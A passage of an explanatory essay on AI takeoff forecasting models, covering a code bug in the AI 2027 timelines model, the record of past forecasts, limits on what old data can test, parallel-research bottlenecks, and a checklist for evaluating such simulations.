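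Lifland and Kokotajlo traced the impossible speed-ups to a bug. The program was supposed to raise AI's boost to research smoothly from 1.1 at the start to 8.5 for a superhuman coder. Lifland meant the code to multiply only the part of the boost above 1, which would grow from 0.1 to 7.5, but it multiplied the whole figure.

| Position between the start and the superhuman coder | Speed-up with the bug | Speed-up as intended |
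|---|---|---|
| A quarter of the distance before the start | 0.66 | 1.03 |
| Start | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Halfway | 3.06 | 1.87 |
| Superhuman coder | 8.5 | 8.5 |

The two versions agree at both ends, so checking only the inputs would not have revealed the mistake. Fixing it made the median date nine months later. Combined with corrections prompted by another critic, Peter Johnson, and a few smaller changes, the fix moved Lifland's median for this method from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 fell from about 55 to 30 per cent.

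After the fix, the accelerating curve matched the past much better. Lifland and Kokotajlo call this partly luck, because they had not run the model backwards before publishing it. They say they would have found the bug if they had. They also caution against relying too heavily on such a test, because METR's trend is noisy and combines three sets of tasks with different properties, and because a trend can change without warning.

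They answer the 15-nanosecond problem by saying that the user should change two inputs together. If doublings get faster as AI improves, a much weaker AI should start with much slower doublings. By this rule, an AI with a 15-nanosecond horizon would take about 16 years to double it, and the horizon would take more than 160 years to reach infinity. This fix is sensible, but the program should apply it automatically by calculating the doubling time from the horizon. Otherwise a user can easily enter a combination that makes no sense.

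They kept the accelerating curve and now think they should have given it more than 45 per cent of the weight. One reason is the argument, also used for the AI Futures Model, that time horizons must eventually become infinite. Another is that long tasks depend heavily on general skills, such as planning and correcting mistakes, which carry over between them. titotal had argued that long tasks may instead be harder for AI to learn because fewer worked examples of them exist.

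Neither argument shows how quickly the doublings should get easier. Lifland tried to estimate this by comparing the difficulty of different steps before looking at what the answers would imply. Comparing a step from one hour to four with a step from one week to four implied that each doubling is about 7 per cent easier than the last. Comparing weeks with years implied 30 per cent. The group's next model used a median of 8 per cent, partly because 30 per cent fitted the past badly.

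titotal also thinks people should not base important decisions on a model like this, one that lacks strong theory or a good record against data. Lifland and Kokotajlo reply that people have to act on some view of the future anyway. Someone deciding whether to go to law school, for instance, is betting on whether AGI will arrive before the degree pays off. Lifland and Kokotajlo would rather combine a flawed model with intuition than use intuition alone. This is a reason to publish a rough model, but it doesn't make the model's dates more accurate.

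### How forecasts have fared

Forecasting is a harder test of a model than fitting old data. Todd found that almost everyone expected too little progress, and the table lists some of the forecasts that were too low, including two of his own. FrontierMath tests difficult mathematics, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests competitive programming.

| Forecaster and question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
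| Todd, FrontierMath score | 32% by the end of 2026 | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd, LiveCodeBench Pro score | 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Most forecasters, METR time horizon at 80% reliability | 3 hours by the end of 2026 | Reached in April 2026 |
| Superforecasters, combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
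| AI researchers, AI solves a major open mathematics problem | About 2054 | September 2026 |

The mathematics forecast came from a survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers in December 2024. Todd did not foresee the breakthrough either, giving it a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027.

Todd gives two main reasons for his misses. In early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old pace and the new one. He also underestimated how quickly a low benchmark score can climb. On a logarithmic scale, going from 2 to 4 per cent is as big a step as going from 10 to 20.

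The errors went in both directions. Todd's median forecast of $225 billion for AI revenue at the end of 2026 may prove too high. Most forecasters correctly expected that AI would not yet have a large effect on GDP or employment.

*AI 2027* predicted faster progress overall than has occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found that measurable progress in 2025 had gone at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. With data up to July 2026, they raised this to about 75 per cent. The 2025 figure depends on the averaging method, since treating each prediction separately instead of grouping them by topic gives a mean of 75 per cent and a median of 84 per cent.

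*AI 2027* shows why a modeller should save the exact prediction in advance. Its best-known graph showed a rising time horizon, and people compared new AI systems with that curve as they came out. But titotal discovered that the curve did not come from the timelines model, and the authors later found that a separate bug had distorted it. By early 2026, horizons were growing at 1.04 times the pace of a typical simulation consistent with the scenario but only 0.66 times the pace of the published curve, so the same data could count as a success or a failure.

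This record is stronger evidence about the inputs to a takeoff model than about takeoff itself. It is a reason to doubt inputs that assume AI progress will soon return to its older, slower pace. However, the misses are not independent, because faster progress in general would make forecasts of mathematics, programming and revenue all too slow.

The prediction most relevant to takeoff was how much AI speeds up AI research. Lifland and Kokotajlo found that progress on this measure was slower than *AI 2027* had predicted, mainly because they had overestimated the initial speed-up. They calculated that at 65 per cent of the predicted pace, the scenario's takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. This calculation slows the takeoff by the same factor as the years before it, which can't be checked against data from 2025.

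### Why old data cannot test the feedback

The feedback term in a takeoff model describes what happens when AI supplies most of the research labour. In older data, people supplied nearly all of that labour, so very different assumptions about the feedback predict almost the same history.

The next table shows how much doubling AI labour would speed up research if everything else stayed the same, for parallel-work exponents (λ) of 0.3 and 1.

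| AI's share of research labour | Gain in pace if λ = 0.3 | Gain in pace if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 50% | 13% | 50% |
| 100% | 23% | 100% |

When AI does 1 per cent of the work, the two assumptions differ by less than one percentage point. That gap is too small to detect when estimates of yearly software progress range from 1.5-fold to tenfold or more. It becomes large only when AI does much of the work.

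Modellers can still use older data to test other parts of the model, such as hardware growth and how quickly new ideas get harder to find. They can also estimate the returns to research from what human researchers achieved. But if they apply that estimate to AI, they assume that millions of AI researchers would behave like a larger human workforce.

The newest data are more informative because AI now does a larger share of the work. If AI has sped up research at Anthropic as much as the AI Futures Project now thinks, the group's earlier forecast of the feedback was too low. Discarding the simulations that don't match the speed-up is a reasonable way to update the forecast, but the revised forecast will then match that figure by construction, so testing it requires a new prediction.

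### Measurements over a short range

Even good measurements of the feedback may not be enough to predict how the curve continues. Ord argues that whether growth explodes depends on the whole relationship between capability and progress, including at levels no AI has reached. Feedback that is weak at one level can be offset by stronger feedback later, and strong feedback can likewise be offset by later weakness.

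He gives the example of a capability measure whose monthly growth rate rises from 10 to 20 to 30 per cent. If the rate keeps rising by ten percentage points a month, capability outgrows every exponential but never becomes infinite, even though the early figures might look like the start of a curve that goes to infinity.

Suppose this curve and the one from the power-law growth equation both now grow at 30 per cent a month, and both rates are rising by ten percentage points a month.

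| Months from now | Capability if the growth rate keeps rising steadily | Capability under the power law |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.42 | 1.44 |
| 2 | 2.23 | 2.69 |
| 3 | 3.86 | infinite |

After a month the curves differ by less than 2 per cent, which is well within the error of any current measure of AI capability. Two months later, one curve has reached infinity while the other has not yet quadrupled.

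Ord still regards strong feedback over a measured range as evidence for an explosion, and weak feedback as evidence against one. He also recommends tracking whether the feedback is strengthening and how far companies can shorten the generation time. For a modeller with a finite threshold, whether the feedback will last for the next 20 doublings or so matters more than whether growth would eventually reach infinity, but current data do not cover those doublings either.

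### Research that has to happen in order

Most takeoff equations let research speed up without limit as researchers are added. With λ at 0.7, a trillion researchers make progress 250 million times as fast as one. Trammell finds this implausible, arguing that no number of today's engineers would double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to find improvements, install them and test them, often over several rounds.

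AI research also has steps that must happen in order. Some calculations in a training run must wait for earlier ones, so more chips can run more experiments at once but don't make each one faster. Researchers also have to learn from one another's results and avoid repeating work. In Trammell's model, useful research effort is therefore either the amount of research labour and equipment or the amount that current methods can use at the same time, whichever is smaller. Better ways to coordinate AI agents would raise the second limit.

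A simple model can include this by letting the limit grow in proportion to S^θ, where S is software efficiency. Once the limit takes effect, each doubling takes 2^(β−λθ) times as long as the last. With λ at 0.7 and the difficulty exponent (β) at 0.5, the possibilities are:

- If θ is 1 or more, the limit keeps up with the AI workforce, and each doubling takes 87 per cent as long as the last, as before.
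- If θ is 0.8, progress still accelerates, but each doubling takes 96 per cent as long.
- If θ is about 0.71, every doubling takes the same time.
- If θ is 0.5, each doubling takes 11 per cent longer, and progress slows down.

We can't infer θ from historical estimates of the returns to research. Trammell thinks that a shortage of researchers usually held progress back in the past, so the limit on working in parallel rarely mattered. Reducing the labour-adjusted exponent (p), as suggested earlier, only roughly approximates this limit. A lower p slows acceleration from the first day, whereas the limit might not affect the first months of a takeoff.

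Other reasons suggest the limit could be high. Copies of an AI can start with the same knowledge, without months of training, and can share code and results. Trammell therefore expects that replacing human researchers with AIs could bring a large one-time jump in how many can work together. Each AI researcher could also become more capable, which would speed up research without adding researchers. But copies of today's models tend to share biases, so a thousand of them may pursue the same bad idea.

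Trammell proposes an experiment to measure the limit. Researchers would give increasingly large groups of AI agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and a fixed amount of time. They could then see at what group size extra agents stop helping, and how much that size increases with better coordination tools. The result would be very useful to modellers, although a well-defined problem is probably easier to divide than most research.

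### Breakthroughs and pauses

A smooth curve leaves out sudden changes in either direction. Ord notes that even the best possible neural network might fall far short of what another kind of AI could do with the same computing power. Progress could therefore level off near the limit of one approach and speed up again after someone finds a better one. In a model with a single ceiling, the first slowdown would be permanent.

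A modeller can add breakthroughs as random events that raise software efficiency or the ceiling. Their frequency and size are hard to choose because there are few past examples. Adding them with invented frequencies may make the range of results reflect the uncertainty better, but it doesn't make the central date more reliable.

Deliberate pauses are easier to include because they only add time. In the small model's base case, a six-month pause lengthens the takeoff from 5.5 to 11.5 months, three times the effect of lowering the returns to research (r) from 1.2 to 1. Many forecasters leave pauses out on purpose and describe what would happen if nobody slowed development. This is reasonable, but it makes their probabilities conditional on nobody pausing, so a reader who thinks a pause is likely should expect later dates.

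### A checklist for someone else's simulation

Before relying on a takeoff model, a reader can check the following:

- Find the equation and identify which assumption makes progress speed up.
- Find out which data the modeller used to set the inputs, and test the model on other data.
- Run the model backwards and look for impossible values.
- Replace the main curve with another that fits the past equally well.
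- Compare the forecast with a simple extrapolation from the same starting point.
- Look for dated predictions about the next six to 12 months, including how much AI will speed up research.
- If another model agrees, check whether the same people chose its inputs.

Some signs suggest that the modeller built the result in:

- The date barely moves when the starting AI becomes a million times weaker.
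- An influential number has no range, or appears only in the code.
- A published graph or fitted curve has no connection to the simulation.
- The modeller rejected estimates because the answer felt too high or too low.
- Every new result leads to a change in the settings, and the modeller never says what evidence would count against the equation.
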